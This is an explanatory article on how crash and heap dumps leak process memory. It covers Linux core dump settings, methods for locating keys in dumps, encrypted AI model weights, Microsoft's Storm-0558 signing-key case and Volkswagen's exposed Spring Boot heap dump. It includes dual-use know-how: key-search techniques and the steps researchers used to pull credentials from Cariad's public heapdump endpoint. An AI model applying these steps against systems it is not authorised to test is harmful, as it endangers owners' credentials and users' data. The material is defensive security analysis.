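# Core dumps, minidumps and crash reports as routes for leaking process memory

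## What a memory dump contains and where it goes

A memory dump is a file containing a copy of a computer's memory, or of one program's share of it, at a single moment. Operating systems write most dumps when a program crashes, so that an engineer can later find the cause with a debugger (a tool for examining the internal state of other programs). The older name, core dump, comes from the magnetic cores used as memory in the computers of the 1950s and 1960s. Dumps remain useful because many faults appear only on machines in real use, perhaps once in a million requests, and cannot be reproduced elsewhere, so the dump is often the only evidence.

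A memory dump includes any secrets the program was holding in memory, such as the passwords, private messages and cryptographic keys that servers keep there. People then copy the file to wherever the debugging happens, which is usually less protected than the machine that crashed.

### Why memory holds secrets in plain form

Encryption protects data well on a disk or a network, but much less inside a running program, because a processor ordinarily needs the unencrypted values to compute with them. A program that decrypts a file must have the key in usable form. Encrypting that key under a second key only moves the problem, because the second key must then be in memory. A program can avoid holding a plain key by using a separate device, such as a hardware security module, that keeps the key inside itself and signs or decrypts on request, but the decrypted data still returns to the program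 in the clear.

Secrets also stay in memory after a program has finished using them. When a program releases a block of memory, the allocator (the library code that hands out memory) normally marks the block as free and leaves the old bytes in place until something overwrites them. Libraries make copies of secrets as well. Within a few milliseconds, a password that arrives over the network may exist in the decrypted network buffer, the parsed request and a temporary string, and the programmer may know about only one of these copies.

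Once a process is dead, the operating system takes back its memory for other programs, so anyone who wants to see the state that caused the fault must save it to a file first. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, saves the memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, with nothing to mark which bytes are, for example, a 32-byte key.

### Five kinds of dump

| Kind | What writes it | Contents by default | Typical size |
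|---|---|---|---|
| Core dump | The operating system's kernel | Registers of every thread, and most of the memory that the process has written to | A few hundred kilobytes for a trivial program, many gigabytes for a large server |
| Minidump | A Windows system library, or a crash library inside the application | Thread stacks, registers, a list of loaded modules | Tens of kilobytes to a few megabytes |
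| Heap dump | A managed runtime such as the Java virtual machine | The objects on the heap, with the value of every field | Roughly the space the objects occupy, so often gigabytes |
| Kernel crash dump | On Linux, a small second kernel that the kdump mechanism starts after the first has failed | The kernel's memory or the whole machine's, depending on configuration | Hundreds of megabytes up to all of the machine's memory |
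| GPU core dump | NVIDIA's driver, if an operator has switched the feature on | State of the GPU's threads and, unless an option excludes it, the GPU's memory | Up to the GPU's memory, which is tens of gigabytes on data-centre cards |

Registers are small storage slots inside the processor. A thread is one line of execution within a process, and its stack holds the arguments and local variables of the functions it is currently running. The heap is the larger region from which a program takes memory as it needs it.

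The size of a dump is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A minidump leaves out most of the heap unless a developer requests full memory, which makes it about as large as a core dump. But even a small minidump can leak a key, because a function that is signing something may well have all or part of the key on its stack, and 32 bytes fit easily into the smallest crash file. Heap dumps keep the names of classes and fields next to the values, so a password may appear under a field named `password`, whereas in a core dump it is a run of unlabelled bytes. Java programs can produce heap dumps on request or when they run out of memory, so a heap dump need not follow a crash. A kernel crash dump can hold disk encryption keys and data passing through the network code, since the kernel handles both.

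### How Linux produces a core dump

On Linux, which most servers run, the kernel notifies processes of events by sending them short notices called signals. The default action of certain signals, including the one for an illegal memory access, is to end the process and produce a core dump, which the Linux man page *core(5)* defines as an image of the process's memory at the time it terminated. A dump doesn't require a fault. In an example on that page, a user starts the `sleep` command, which only waits, types control-backslash, and gets a dump of 282,624 bytes. The debugger gdb also has a `gcore` command that dumps a process while it is still running.

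The kernel then checks the process's dumpable flag, which determines whether a dump may happen and who may read it. In the Linux kernel source code, this check comes before any work on the file, and if the flag is 0, the kernel writes no dump. The normal value, 1, permits a dump that belongs to the process's own user. A program can set its own flag to 0 or 1 with the system call described in the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)*.

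The kernel also changes the flag on its own. A set-user-ID program runs with the rights of its owner, often the administrator account root, no matter who starts it. If an ordinary user could start such a program, crash it and own the dump, that user could read whatever the program had loaded with its owner's rights. To prevent this, the kernel resets the flag when a process runs a set-user-ID program or otherwise changes its effective user ID. A web server that starts as root and then switches to a weaker account therefore loses its normal dumpable status unless its code turns the flag back on.

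The value after such a reset comes from a system-wide setting, `suid_dumpable`, which defaults to 0. The kernel documentation, as reproduced in Sysctl Explorer's *suid dumpable*, describes 1 as insecure and meant only for debugging, because it lets regular users examine the memory of privileged processes. With 2, the kernel writes the dump as root, and only to an absolute path or to a program or socket that collects dumps. A process cannot choose 2 for itself. Linux allowed this from version 2.6.13 to 2.6.17, but the developers removed the feature for security reasons.

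The dumpable flag also controls some access to running processes. According to the Linux man-pages, a debugger cannot use `ptrace`, the usual interface for inspecting a live process, to attach to a process that is not dumpable. The flag also affects who owns the files in `/proc`, where Linux exposes information about each running process, according to the man-pages' *proc_pid(5)*. A program that marks itself undumpable therefore makes its live memory harder to read, and it loses that protection if it turns the flag back on to get crash reports.

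If the flag permits a dump, the kernel stops the other threads of the process and waits until each is inactive, so that their register contents are in memory and can be included in the dump. It then reads `core_pattern`, a line of text that an administrator sets for the whole machine. The first character of the line determines where the dump goes.

If the `core_pattern` setting begins with an ordinary character, the kernel writes the dump to a file. By default, the file is named `core` and goes in the process's working directory. The kernel creates it with permissions that let only its owner read it, and won't follow a symbolic link at the file's path. It writes no dump if the file system cannot preserve the file's owner or permissions, as can happen on a USB stick with a simple Windows file system.

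A vertical bar means that the kernel starts the program named after the bar and pipes the dump to it. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, wrote that this should be the most common arrangement by now (Brauner (2025), in *[PATCH v8 0/9] coredump*). On many distributions the program is `systemd-coredump`, which typically compresses each dump and puts it in `/var/lib/systemd/coredump/`. The program, called a crash handler, starts as root and outside any container. A container is a set of processes with its own restricted view of files and other processes. When a program in a container crashes, its memory therefore goes to a program on the host machine, despite the container's isolation. Security modules such as SELinux still apply to the handler, but Brauner complained that its "full kernel privileges" force its developers to use awkward workarounds to drop them safely. Some handlers have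 also let users read privileged dumps through races, in which an attacker swaps one process for another while the handler is still checking.

An at-sign means that the kernel sends the dump to a socket, a channel to a program that is already running. Brauner proposed this mode in spring 2025 so that a system would no longer need to start a privileged helper for every crash, and Linus Torvalds merged it into Linux 6.16 (*Merge tag 'vfs-6.16-rc1.coredump'*). The receiving server can find out from the kernel which process crashed and whether it must treat the dump as sensitive and keep it from ordinary users. An earlier version of the patches used sockets without a path in the file system. Brauner later explained that an unprivileged attacker could claim the address of such a socket when the server crashed or restarted, and then receive the dumps of privileged programs. A later change in the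 Linux kernel source lets the server reject a dump before the kernel has sent any memory.

The handler is a risk because other programs' memory passes through it. Brauner therefore advises socket servers to mark themselves as non-dumpable. For pipes, the kernel gives the helper a special size limit that keeps it from dumping core.

Each process has a limit on the size of its core file, `RLIMIT_CORE`, and zero means no file. Tenable's *1.5.1 Ensure core dumps are restricted*, a hardening rule from a security company, tells administrators to set a hard limit of zero for all users, which they cannot raise. That works where the kernel writes a file, but when the kernel sends the dump to a pipe or a socket, it replaces the limit with infinity. A pipe handler can still learn the original limit, because `core_pattern` can pass it along as `%c`, but it discards the dump only if its developers wrote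 it to do so. By then the memory has already left the crashed process. Even with files, a limit above zero doesn't keep secrets out, because the kernel still writes part of the dump before it reaches the limit.

The last step is choosing which memory regions to dump. A process's memory consists of mappings, which are ranges of addresses that each have their own purpose. Each bit (binary digit) of a number called `coredump_filter` controls whether the dump includes one type of mapping. The table follows the Linux man-pages.

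| Bit | Type of memory | In the dump by default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Private anonymous (heap, stacks) | Yes |
| 1 | Shared anonymous | Yes |
| 2 | Private, backed by a file | No |
| 3 | Shared, backed by a file | No |
| 4 | First page of program and library files (ELF headers) | Yes, with a common kernel option |
| 5 | Private huge pages | Yes |
| 6 | Shared huge pages | No |
| 7 | Private DAX pages | No |
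| 8 | Shared DAX pages | No |

Linux's `coredump_filter` setting controls which kinds of memory go into a core dump. Anonymous memory has no file behind it. Huge pages are larger units of memory that big programs use for speed, and DAX pages map storage directly into a program's addresses without a copy in between. The default sets bits 0, 1, 4 and 5, whose values of 1, 2, 16 and 32 add up to 51, which Linux displays in hexadecimal as 33. The Linux man-pages' *core(5)* (2026) gives this default. A program inherits the setting from the process that started it, so an administrator can set it once in a shell or a start script.

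The default is sensible for debugging, because an engineer can get program files from elsewhere, while the heap and stacks exist only in memory. It is close to the worst choice for secrecy, because the heap and stacks hold keys. A file's contents also go into the dump if the program reads them into a buffer, which is anonymous memory, but not if the program maps the file into its address space without modifying it.

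According to the Linux kernel's source code, the table's categories are only approximate. Bit 0 covers private mappings that the program has written to, so a change to one page of a privately mapped file can bring the whole mapping into the dump. Shared memory counts as anonymous if its file no longer has a name in the file system. Otherwise it falls under bit 3, and the kernel leaves it out by default. Programmers can also exclude a particular region by marking it `MADV_DONTDUMP`, which applies to ordinary memory whatever the filter's value.

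### Written, stored, moved, opened

The life of a dump has four stages, and different people can reach it at each.

The kernel or a library inside the application writes the dump in the seconds after the crash. Whatever receives the dump at this point gets all of its contents. Dumpable flags, filters and exclusions matter only at this stage, because they determine what goes into the file.

A dump is usually stored on the disk of the machine that crashed. File permissions protect it from other ordinary users, but not from root or anyone who obtains the disk or a backup. `systemd-coredump` compresses dumps, but this does not protect their contents. Configuration determines how long the file is kept, and an old dump can be worth stealing if it contains a key that is still valid.

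Engineers usually debug a dump on another machine, because production machines generally lack source code and the symbol files that translate addresses into function names. Security teams also dislike engineers logging in to production. An engineer extracts the file (with `systemd`, one `coredumpctl` command does it) and copies it to a debugging environment or attaches it to a support ticket, or the application uploads it to a crash reporting service. The copy gets whatever protection its new location has, regardless of the original's permissions, and the original often stays where it was.

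An ordinary core dump isn't limited to the memory that explains the crash, and anyone who has the file can open it in a debugger or search it. An engineer trying to find out why a pointer was null can therefore also read any session tokens that were in memory for logged-in users when the process crashed.

### How a short key turns up among gigabytes

The size of a memory dump gives little protection to the keys in it, because several search methods can help find them, even though a 64-gigabyte dump has nearly 69 billion positions where a 32-byte key could start and a random key has no obvious pattern.

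Secrets stored as text are easy to find in a dump. Many credentials begin with a fixed string so that software can recognise them. Access key identifiers for Amazon's cloud often start with `AKIA`, and private keys in the common PEM format start with a line that reads "BEGIN PRIVATE KEY" or something similar. The Unix program `strings` prints every run of readable characters in a file. Searching its output for a few of these beginnings takes minutes even on a very large dump, and requires no knowledge of the program that crashed.

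Binary keys are harder to find. *Playing "Hide and Seek" with Stored Keys* (Adi Shamir and Nicko van Someren, 1999) describes how to scan for short stretches of high randomness, since keys lack the repeated patterns found in program code and text. The method is crude because compressed and encrypted data also look random, and a dump from a modern server contains plenty of both.

A much more precise method relies on how encryption software stores keys in memory. AES, the most common cipher for bulk data, expands its key into a schedule, a longer list of values for the successive rounds of the cipher. Software normally computes this schedule once and keeps it in memory. For a 32-byte key, the schedule is 240 bytes long. The first 32 bytes are the key itself, and a fixed public formula gives the other 208. At each position in memory, a search program treats the next 32 bytes as a key, computes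 the values that should follow, and compares them with the bytes that do follow. J. Alex Halderman and colleagues used this method in *Lest We Remember* (2008) to recover keys from memory chips shortly after a computer had lost power.

Searching a dump for a key schedule produces very few false matches. The formula produces the schedule in 4-byte words, and a random word has a 1 in 2³² chance of matching the expected one. Across the 2³⁶ positions of a 64-gigabyte dump of random bytes, checking one word would leave about 16 false matches, and checking a second would reduce the expected number to about 2⁻²⁸. Halderman's team had to tolerate errors because the memory chips lost some of their contents without power. A core dump normally has no such errors, so an exact comparison is enough. The method fails against software that recomputes the schedule each time or stores it in an unusual layout.

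RSA is a common method for digital signatures, and its private keys can be found in a memory dump by their file format or their mathematics. Programs often hold the keys in a standard encoding that begins with a recognisable sequence of bytes, and Halderman and colleagues searched for that sequence. Where the encoding is absent, the public key can be used to search instead. It contains a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows *n* can read each stretch of the dump of the right length as a number and test whether it divides *n*. A number that does is one of the primes, and the whole private key can be calculated from it.

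An elliptic-curve signing key is about 32 random bytes, with no key schedule or factors to help a searcher recognize it. But the searcher usually has the public key and can check whether each candidate private key produces it. If one processor core checks 50,000 candidates a second, and keys start at multiples of eight bytes, as memory allocators usually arrange, searching 64 gigabytes takes about two days. For a symmetric key, the searcher can try each candidate on an encrypted file and see whether the file decrypts to something sensible.

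### Encrypted weights, attestation and confidential VMs

An AI model's weights are the numbers produced by its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. They often take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a company that places them on machines it doesn't fully control may ship them as encrypted files. The weight decryption key, a short symmetric key that is commonly 32 bytes, decrypts them. A thief who already has the encrypted files needs only this key, which is far easier to copy out of a data centre than the weights. The server has to hold the key, at least briefly, while it loads the model, and after that it holds the decrypted weights in its own memory or the GPU's, so a dump can contain the key or the weights.

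The company can use attestation to control which machines get the key. The processor signs a statement of what software is running, normally as cryptographic fingerprints, and a key server checks the statement against a list of approved versions before releasing the key. Attestation goes together with the confidential VM, a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) whose memory the processor shields from the host. A host administrator who copies the guest's memory gets ciphertext. However, software inside the guest, including its kernel when it writes a core dump, reads that memory unencrypted. If the kernel writes the dump unencrypted to a disk that the host provides, the host can read the guest's memory contents from the file.

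## Microsoft's stolen signing key and the crash dump that was never found

Microsoft gave the best-known account of a key leaking through a crash dump, but has since corrected its central claim. In September 2023, the company wrote that a dump had carried a signing key out of a protected network and into a debugging environment, where a Chinese espionage group could reach it. In March 2024, it wrote that it had not found any dump containing the key.

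### The forged tokens

When a user logs in to a web mail service, the login system gives the browser a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user and carries a digital signature. The mail server checks the signature with a public key and opens the mailbox if the signature is valid. Anyone who holds the matching private key, called the signing key, can therefore create a working token for any user without a password.

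In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using forged tokens of this kind to read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and private experts that examined major incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. It counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts as victims. The group read the mail of the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

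The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June through an alert rule its security staff had written for a log of mailbox accesses. At the time, Microsoft sold that log only with a premium licence. Microsoft's investigators first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. On 26 June they found that Microsoft's login system had not issued the tokens, even though they carried valid signatures from a key Microsoft had created in 2016.

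According to the Board, Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed the change. The company had been replacing its consumer signing keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a large outage linked to the manual process. It also had no alarm for keys that were too old.

The stolen key should also have worked only for consumer mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the failure to 2018, when the company began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts at one shared address, so each application had to check which kind of key had signed a token. The mail system moved to the shared address in 2022, and its developers assumed that a Microsoft library made this check. The library checked only the signature, so the mail system accepted tokens signed with a consumer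 key for business mail.

Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 11 July 2023 without explaining how the group had obtained the key. Three days later, it called this "a matter of ongoing investigation", according to TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks*.

### The explanation of September 2023

On 6 September Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation and reported its findings. Its signing systems run in an isolated production network. Employees who work there need background checks, dedicated accounts, special workstations and hardware login devices. They cannot use email or browse the web there, because attackers commonly get in that way. The corporate network, where most work happens, allows both, so company policy required that keys never leave the production network.

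According to Microsoft, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a process dump that contained the 2016 key. Microsoft then moved the dump to a debugging environment on its internet-connected corporate network. Sometime after April 2021, Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to this environment.

In this account three controls had failed to stop the key, and a fourth had failed to record the theft.

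Redaction should have removed sensitive data from the dump. Microsoft said the key remained because of a race condition, which Computer Weekly described as a fault that arises when two processes or threads try to use the same resource at once. Microsoft did not identify the processes involved.

Detection in production should then have caught anything that redaction had missed. It failed to detect the key, and staff believed the dump was clean when they moved it.

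After the dump arrived in the debugging environment, credential scanning software, which searches stored files for passwords and keys, missed the key. Secrets are easier for scanners to find in source code, where they are usually text, than in dumps, where a key may be raw bytes.

Detection in production and scanning afterwards can also miss the same keys. If each misses one key in a hundred and their misses are unrelated, both will miss one key in ten thousand. But if both programs look for the same patterns, the second will usually miss any key that the first missed, so it adds very little.

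By 2023 Microsoft no longer had logs that could show whether the intruder had copied the dump, so it called this route "the most probable mechanism" but did not call it proven. Keeping the logs longer could have settled the question, though it could not have prevented the theft.

Microsoft reported that it had corrected the race condition and improved its detection and scanning. The press largely treated the matter as explained. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* counted six security mistakes in the company's account, and The Stack, a technology news site, later recalled a commentator who had praised Microsoft's post as a new standard for openness about incidents. The Stack also pointed out that the caveat about logs covered only the last step, when the intruder copied the file. Microsoft had presented the earlier steps as findings, stating that a dump existed,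 that it contained the key, and that it had moved to the corporate network.

### The correction of March 2024

On 12 March 2024 Microsoft placed an addendum at the top of the same web page. It changed four points.

Most importantly, Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key. It didn't say whether it had examined the April 2021 dump and found no key, or whether that file no longer existed. If the dump survived and didn't contain the key, that would count heavily against the theory, but if it had been deleted, the theory would remain untested.

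Microsoft also changed its account of the race condition, now saying that it affected only whether the dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key could be in the dump. The revised account no longer explained how a key could have survived redaction. The list of repairs further down the page still describes the race condition as having let the signing key into dumps.

In September, Microsoft had written as though the dump had been moved, calling the transfer consistent with its standard debugging process. It now explained that it had meant only that its rules had not prohibited such transfers, which "thus could have happened". The rules have since been changed to prohibit them.

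Microsoft also wrote that its investigations had revealed limitations in credential scanning, which it would address as it discovered them. In September it had marked the scanner's failure as corrected. But without a dump, it had no known failure to correct and no example of the missed key to test the improved scanner on. The case therefore gives no measured miss rate for scanning dumps. It does show that a company with large security teams was still finding gaps in its scanners months after announcing a fix, so a clean scan is a poor reason to move a dump somewhere less protected.

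Microsoft said its "leading hypothesis" was still that operational errors had let key material leave the signing environment, and that the group had then reached it in a debugging environment through the engineer's account. The wording no longer mentions a crash dump.

### What the review board found

The Board published its report three weeks later, after interviewing 20 organisations, including Microsoft. Its central finding was that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Microsoft had no logs or other evidence that the key had ever been in a crash dump or been taken from one, and had only theorised that such a leak was technically feasible.

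Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider who stole the key when it was created and an adversary with a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would notice if it did. This work was still going on nine months after the intrusion was discovered.

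Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publishing the September post that it was inaccurate. It had not decided whether to publish an update. When the Board asked again in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update in the "near future", and it published the addendum a week later, more than six months after the original post.

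Microsoft and the Board disagreed about how much this delay mattered. Microsoft told the Board early in the review that the errors were "not material". At a June 2024 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Brad Smith, the company's president, argued that its hypothesis about the cause had changed, but not in a way that gave customers useful information to act on (*Microsoft President Testifies on Past Security Failures, Accountability Measures*, 2024). Clay Higgins, a member of the committee, told Smith that he did not accept this as "thoroughly honest". Smith answered that he had raised the same point inside the company.

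The Board's case is stronger, because if a company doesn't know how a thief got in, the route may still be open. Customers who read the September post had reason to think that Microsoft had found the hole and repaired it, and they judged the safety of its cloud on that basis. The Board added that nobody had established whether the group had taken other keys. It recommended that cloud providers promptly correct significant errors in their public statements.

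The Board reported that Microsoft had come to regard the crash dump theory as no more probable than its other theories. Yet the addendum kept a leading hypothesis in which the key ended up in the debugging environment, and the Board took this to mean that Microsoft had not withdrawn the dump theory as a likely cause. These positions are consistent if the hypothesis covers any mistake that could have put the key there, such as copying a configuration file, but Microsoft has not said so explicitly.

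### How strong the link to 2021 is

The leading hypothesis involves an earlier intrusion. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology firm. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of one of the firm's engineers. After the purchase Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which the engineer used on that device. The group captured a login token and replayed it to enter the corporate network as the engineer. According to the Board, this intrusion lasted from April to August 2021, and the group read documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, apparently looking for information about identity systems.

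Storm-0558, a group interested in login systems, was inside Microsoft's corporate network in the months after the signing system crashed. Microsoft links this intrusion to the key theft because it knows of no other time the group entered its network. That makes the intrusion a reasonable place to look first, but Microsoft had no direct evidence connecting it to the theft. The company could also have missed another intrusion during the roughly seven years between the key's creation and the discovery of its misuse.

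The long delay before the key's first known use is little help in dating the theft. Smith told the House Committee on Homeland Security that he thought the group had stored the key until it was ready, knowing that Microsoft would probably discover it soon after its first use. He spoke as though the group had acquired the key in 2021, a date the Board did not consider established. The error in the mail system may also partly explain the delay, because business mail began accepting consumer keys only after the 2022 change. A key stolen in 2021 could not have opened the State Department's mailboxes before then. But the same reasoning fits a theft in 2018 or in early 2023.

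Microsoft also scanned its network for copies of the 2016 key, and the Board noted that this work was continuing. This is easier than ordinary credential scanning because Microsoft has the key and can search for its exact bytes. A thorough search that found nothing would be some evidence that no copy remains in a debugging environment. It would be much weaker evidence about what happened in 2021, because a search cannot find files deleted years ago and can miss those in compressed archives that the scanner doesn't unpack.

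### What the case establishes about moving dumps

The evidence about Microsoft's own practice is much better than the evidence about the theft. Microsoft says its rules did not forbid staff to take crash dumps out of the network where its most valuable keys were in use, and that a race condition affected whether a dump could leave that network. Dumps ended up in a debugging environment on a network with email and web access, and at least one ordinary corporate account could open that environment. Microsoft had little reason to invent such weaknesses in its own defences, and it considered taking dumps out of the network risky enough to ban.

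Regardless of how Storm-0558 got the key, the background checks and special workstations around production don't protect a copy of a signing server's memory once it is in a debugging environment.

The case is not a proven example of a crash dump leaking a key. Nobody has shown that redaction failed on the April 2021 dump, that a scanner missed a real key in it, or that the intruder opened it.

Most of the remedies the Board recommended would have worked however the key was stolen. One was to replace signing keys automatically at short intervals, such as every month. Had Microsoft done this, a key in a dump from April 2021 would have been useless long before May 2023. The Board also favoured tokens that the provider records in a database when it issues them. A mail server can then reject a token with a valid signature if the login system has no record of issuing it. This method does not work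 for outside services that rely on the cloud provider's logins.

The Board recommended that providers log all access to their identity systems and signing keys, and retain the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. For some valuable types of log it suggested ten years or more. Microsoft revoked the 2016 key in June 2023, so under the two-year rule it would have kept records from 2016 until at least mid-2025. The recommendation does not mention debugging environments by name. But if a debugging environment can hold the memory of a signing server, its access logs need to be kept as long, because Microsoft lacked those records when it tried to test its own theory.

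### Later statements

Later statements have not explained how the group got the key. At the June 2024 hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, complained that this was still unknown (transcript in Miller, 2024, *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft's Cybersecurity Shortfalls*). Smith accepted responsibility for every finding in the Board's report. An undated BTW Media article also describes the route as unknown in the public record.

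*Securing our future*, Microsoft's April 2025 progress report on its security programme, lists changes that help against the methods "that we suspect" the group used. The wording shows that nearly two years after the intrusion, Microsoft still only suspected what those methods were. The company had moved the signing keys for consumer and business accounts into hardware security modules and a protected area that Windows creates with virtualisation, and now replaces the keys automatically. It had also moved the consumer signing service into confidential VMs and was moving the business service too.

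A key that never leaves a hardware module cannot end up in a dump of the signing program. The move to confidential VMs does not rule out such a leak, because software inside the VM can still write a dump. The ban on taking dumps out of production is therefore still necessary.

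## Volkswagen's exposed heap dump

In the Volkswagen leak of 2024, unlike the Microsoft case, outsiders obtained the dump, used the credentials in it and counted the data those credentials gave access to. The security researcher Flüpke and the data journalist Michael Kreil presented the case that December in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is parked") at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly conference of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hacker association. The data came from Cariad, the Volkswagen subsidiary that develops the group's software. A Cariad server produced a copy of its memory for anyone who requested the right web address, although no program had crashed.

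### What a Java heap dump holds

Java programs run inside the Java virtual machine (JVM), which allocates memory for each object a program creates and reclaims it once nothing refers to the object. To do this, the JVM must be able to find every object, its class and the other objects it refers to. A heap dump records this information and the objects' contents. An engineer can open the dump in an analysis tool, list the objects that take up the most memory, and follow the references to see what is keeping them in memory.

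The JVM can leave objects that the program no longer uses out of a heap dump, but this does little to protect secrets. A server that reads from cloud storage all day keeps its storage credentials in use, so any heap dump will include them. Java also gives programmers no ordinary way to erase a password held as a string, because strings cannot change after they are created. Since Java 9, the JVM has stored text in Western European characters at one byte per character, so such a password appears in the dump as readable text.

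### Why Spring Boot serves one over the web

Operators often want a heap dump from a program that is still working, typically a server whose memory use climbs for days because a list in it never stops growing. The JVM's command-line tools can dump the heap, but an engineer has to log in to the machine to use them, and companies that run their software in containers often don't allow that.

Spring Boot, a widely used framework for building Java web applications, has an optional module called Actuator that adds web addresses, called endpoints, for checking on a running application. One shows whether the application is healthy, and another shows what its threads are doing. Spring's *Heap Dump (heapdump)* documents the endpoint at `/actuator/heapdump`, which responds to a plain GET request, the kind a browser sends to open a page. The code behind it, in Spring's *Class HeapDumpWebEndpoint*, makes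 the JVM write its heap to a file, which Spring Boot then sends to whoever made the request.

Another Actuator endpoint, `env`, lists the application's settings and masks passwords. The heap dump contains the same settings unmasked, because the application needs the real values.

### From a web address to cloud storage

The slides describe a search that began with Subfinder, a free program that collects the names of a company's servers from public sources. Next came directory enumeration, in which a program tries a long list of common paths on each server and notes which ones respond. One path that responded was `/actuator/heapdump`. Flüpke said he could retrieve the dump because it had no password protection, according to a CSO Online report reproduced in Beyond Identity's *Volkswagen massive data leak caused by a failure to secure AWS credentials*.

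Each request to the address on the slides makes the JVM produce a new heap dump. Deleting old dumps would therefore not have helped, and the file contained credentials that were in memory at the time of the request. Some press accounts suggest instead that an old file had been left exposed. heise online's *Stored in the cloud*, for instance, describes a copy of the latest memory dump of a Cariad application.

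The researchers then ran `strings` on the file, and their slides show two names from the output, `CLIENT_ID` and `CLIENT_SECRET`. These identify a program to a login system, much as a user name and password identify a person. The capital letters suggest environment variables, which are a common way to pass secrets to a program when it starts. A Spring application normally reads all its environment variables onto its heap.

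The next slide reads "Token Exchange". In a token exchange, a login system accepts one credential and issues a token that other services will accept, sometimes on behalf of a particular user. *Things to add to CW1 2025* (gmodzelewski, 2025), a blog post from inside the software company Red Hat, treats the login system as a second cause of the leak, alongside the heap dump. Not knowing which product Volkswagen used, gmodzelewski looked at whether Red Hat's own, Keycloak, would have allowed the same thing. This is worth asking because a login system can refuse to issue tokens for customers' accounts to a program that only handles battery data.

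The dump also contained keys to Amazon's cloud, AWS, which were active and in plain text according to the security company Wiz (*Volkswagen data leak through Spring Boot Actuator misconfiguration*, 2024). According to heise online, the keys gave access to the storage where Cariad kept its vehicle data. Steevens's *Comment on the VW data breach* lists both the AWS keys and the client IDs and secrets for Volkswagen's identity service. The AWS keys probably gave access to the stored vehicle events and the client secrets to customer records, though this isn't explicit in the published accounts.

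### What the credentials opened

| Data | Amount | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment data | Over 15 million records | Vehicle identification number, model, year, country, user ID |
| User data | Over 600,000 records | User ID, name, email address, and for some people date of birth, mobile number and postal address |
| Event data | 9.5 TB | Status messages from vehicles, including coordinates |

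The event data covered 807,357 electric vehicles and included 893,392,605 positions, about 1,100 per vehicle. For 468,721 vehicles, the coordinates had six decimal places. A millionth of a degree of latitude is about 11 centimetres, so these positions identify a single parking space. The other 338,636 vehicles had coordinates with one decimal place, which is precise to about ten kilometres and shows little more than which town a car is in.

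The precise positions belonged to Volkswagen and Seat models, according to heise online. The slides' estimates for the Audi and Škoda models add up to about 338,000, which matches the size of the group with imprecise positions. So Volkswagen had shortened the coordinates for only two of the four brands, which the speakers counted among its mistakes. If it had shortened them for all four, the same heap dump would have led to a much less harmful leak.

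The three sets of data reveal more when combined. Enrolment records connect a vehicle to a user ID, and user records connect the user ID to a name. Cariad said it had never merged its data in a way that allowed conclusions about individuals, but an outsider with the same files could do so. Kreil's maps showed where people lived and worked, where they took their children to school, and who parked outside a brothel or an embassy. He also identified vehicles belonging to the Hamburg police and people who probably worked for German intelligence services. For the public maps, the speakers replaced the real positions with random points drawn from clusters of at least five vehicles.

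### "A very complex, multi-stage process"

Volkswagen told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that the data had been accessed in a very complex, multi-stage process. The speakers put this quotation on a slide directly after the download of the heap dump. On the next slide they grandly called `strings` a binary analysis tool, and at the token exchange they repeated Volkswagen's phrase with a question mark.

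Reaching the data took several stages, as Volkswagen said. Someone had to find the server, guess the path, search the file, and know how to use a client secret and an AWS key. But none of these steps required a software flaw or inside knowledge of Cariad's systems. Free tools can do the first three, and Amazon and the makers of login systems publish instructions for the last. Heise online listed "bored teenagers" among the people who could have managed it, and Linus Neumann, a spokesman for the CCC, compared the data's protection to a huge bunch of keys under a doormat that was too small.

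The stages matter more as places where Cariad could have stopped an intruder. AWS lets customers restrict a key so that, even if stolen, it works only from their own network. Replacing keys often, one of the remedies for Microsoft's stolen signing key, would have helped less, because an intruder whose key had expired could have downloaded another heap dump.

The speakers proposed encrypting all private data, which works only if the decryption key is not in the heap dump. Amazon's storage can encrypt files on its disks, but it decrypts them for anyone with valid credentials. If the application encrypts the data itself with a symmetric key, that key is on the heap too. Public-key encryption would be safer, because an application that only collects data needs only the public key.

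### How Cariad responded

According to heise online, an anonymous whistleblower discovered the data. Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* gives 26 November 2024 as the date the CCC told Cariad. Reporting such a find carries some legal risk in Germany, where a provision known as the hacker paragraph covers preparations for spying on data. The speakers said that people who check a company's security can face up to two years in prison, and referred them to the CCC's disclosure department.

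Cariad's technical staff reacted within hours and closed the security gap. According to heise online, they did not try to play down the incident. The CCC praised them for acting "quickly, thoroughly and responsibly". Cariad blamed the exposure on a misconfiguration in two applications.

But the first repair was incomplete, because one of the compromised passwords still worked. The speakers' closing list of things Volkswagen had forgotten included both this password and the heap dump address. Closing the address stops new dumps, but every secret in the dumps people have already downloaded stays valid until someone changes it. It is easy to miss one, because an application can hold dozens of secrets, including some that a library loaded without the developers thinking about it. The safest way to list them is to take a heap dump of the application and search it as an intruder would.

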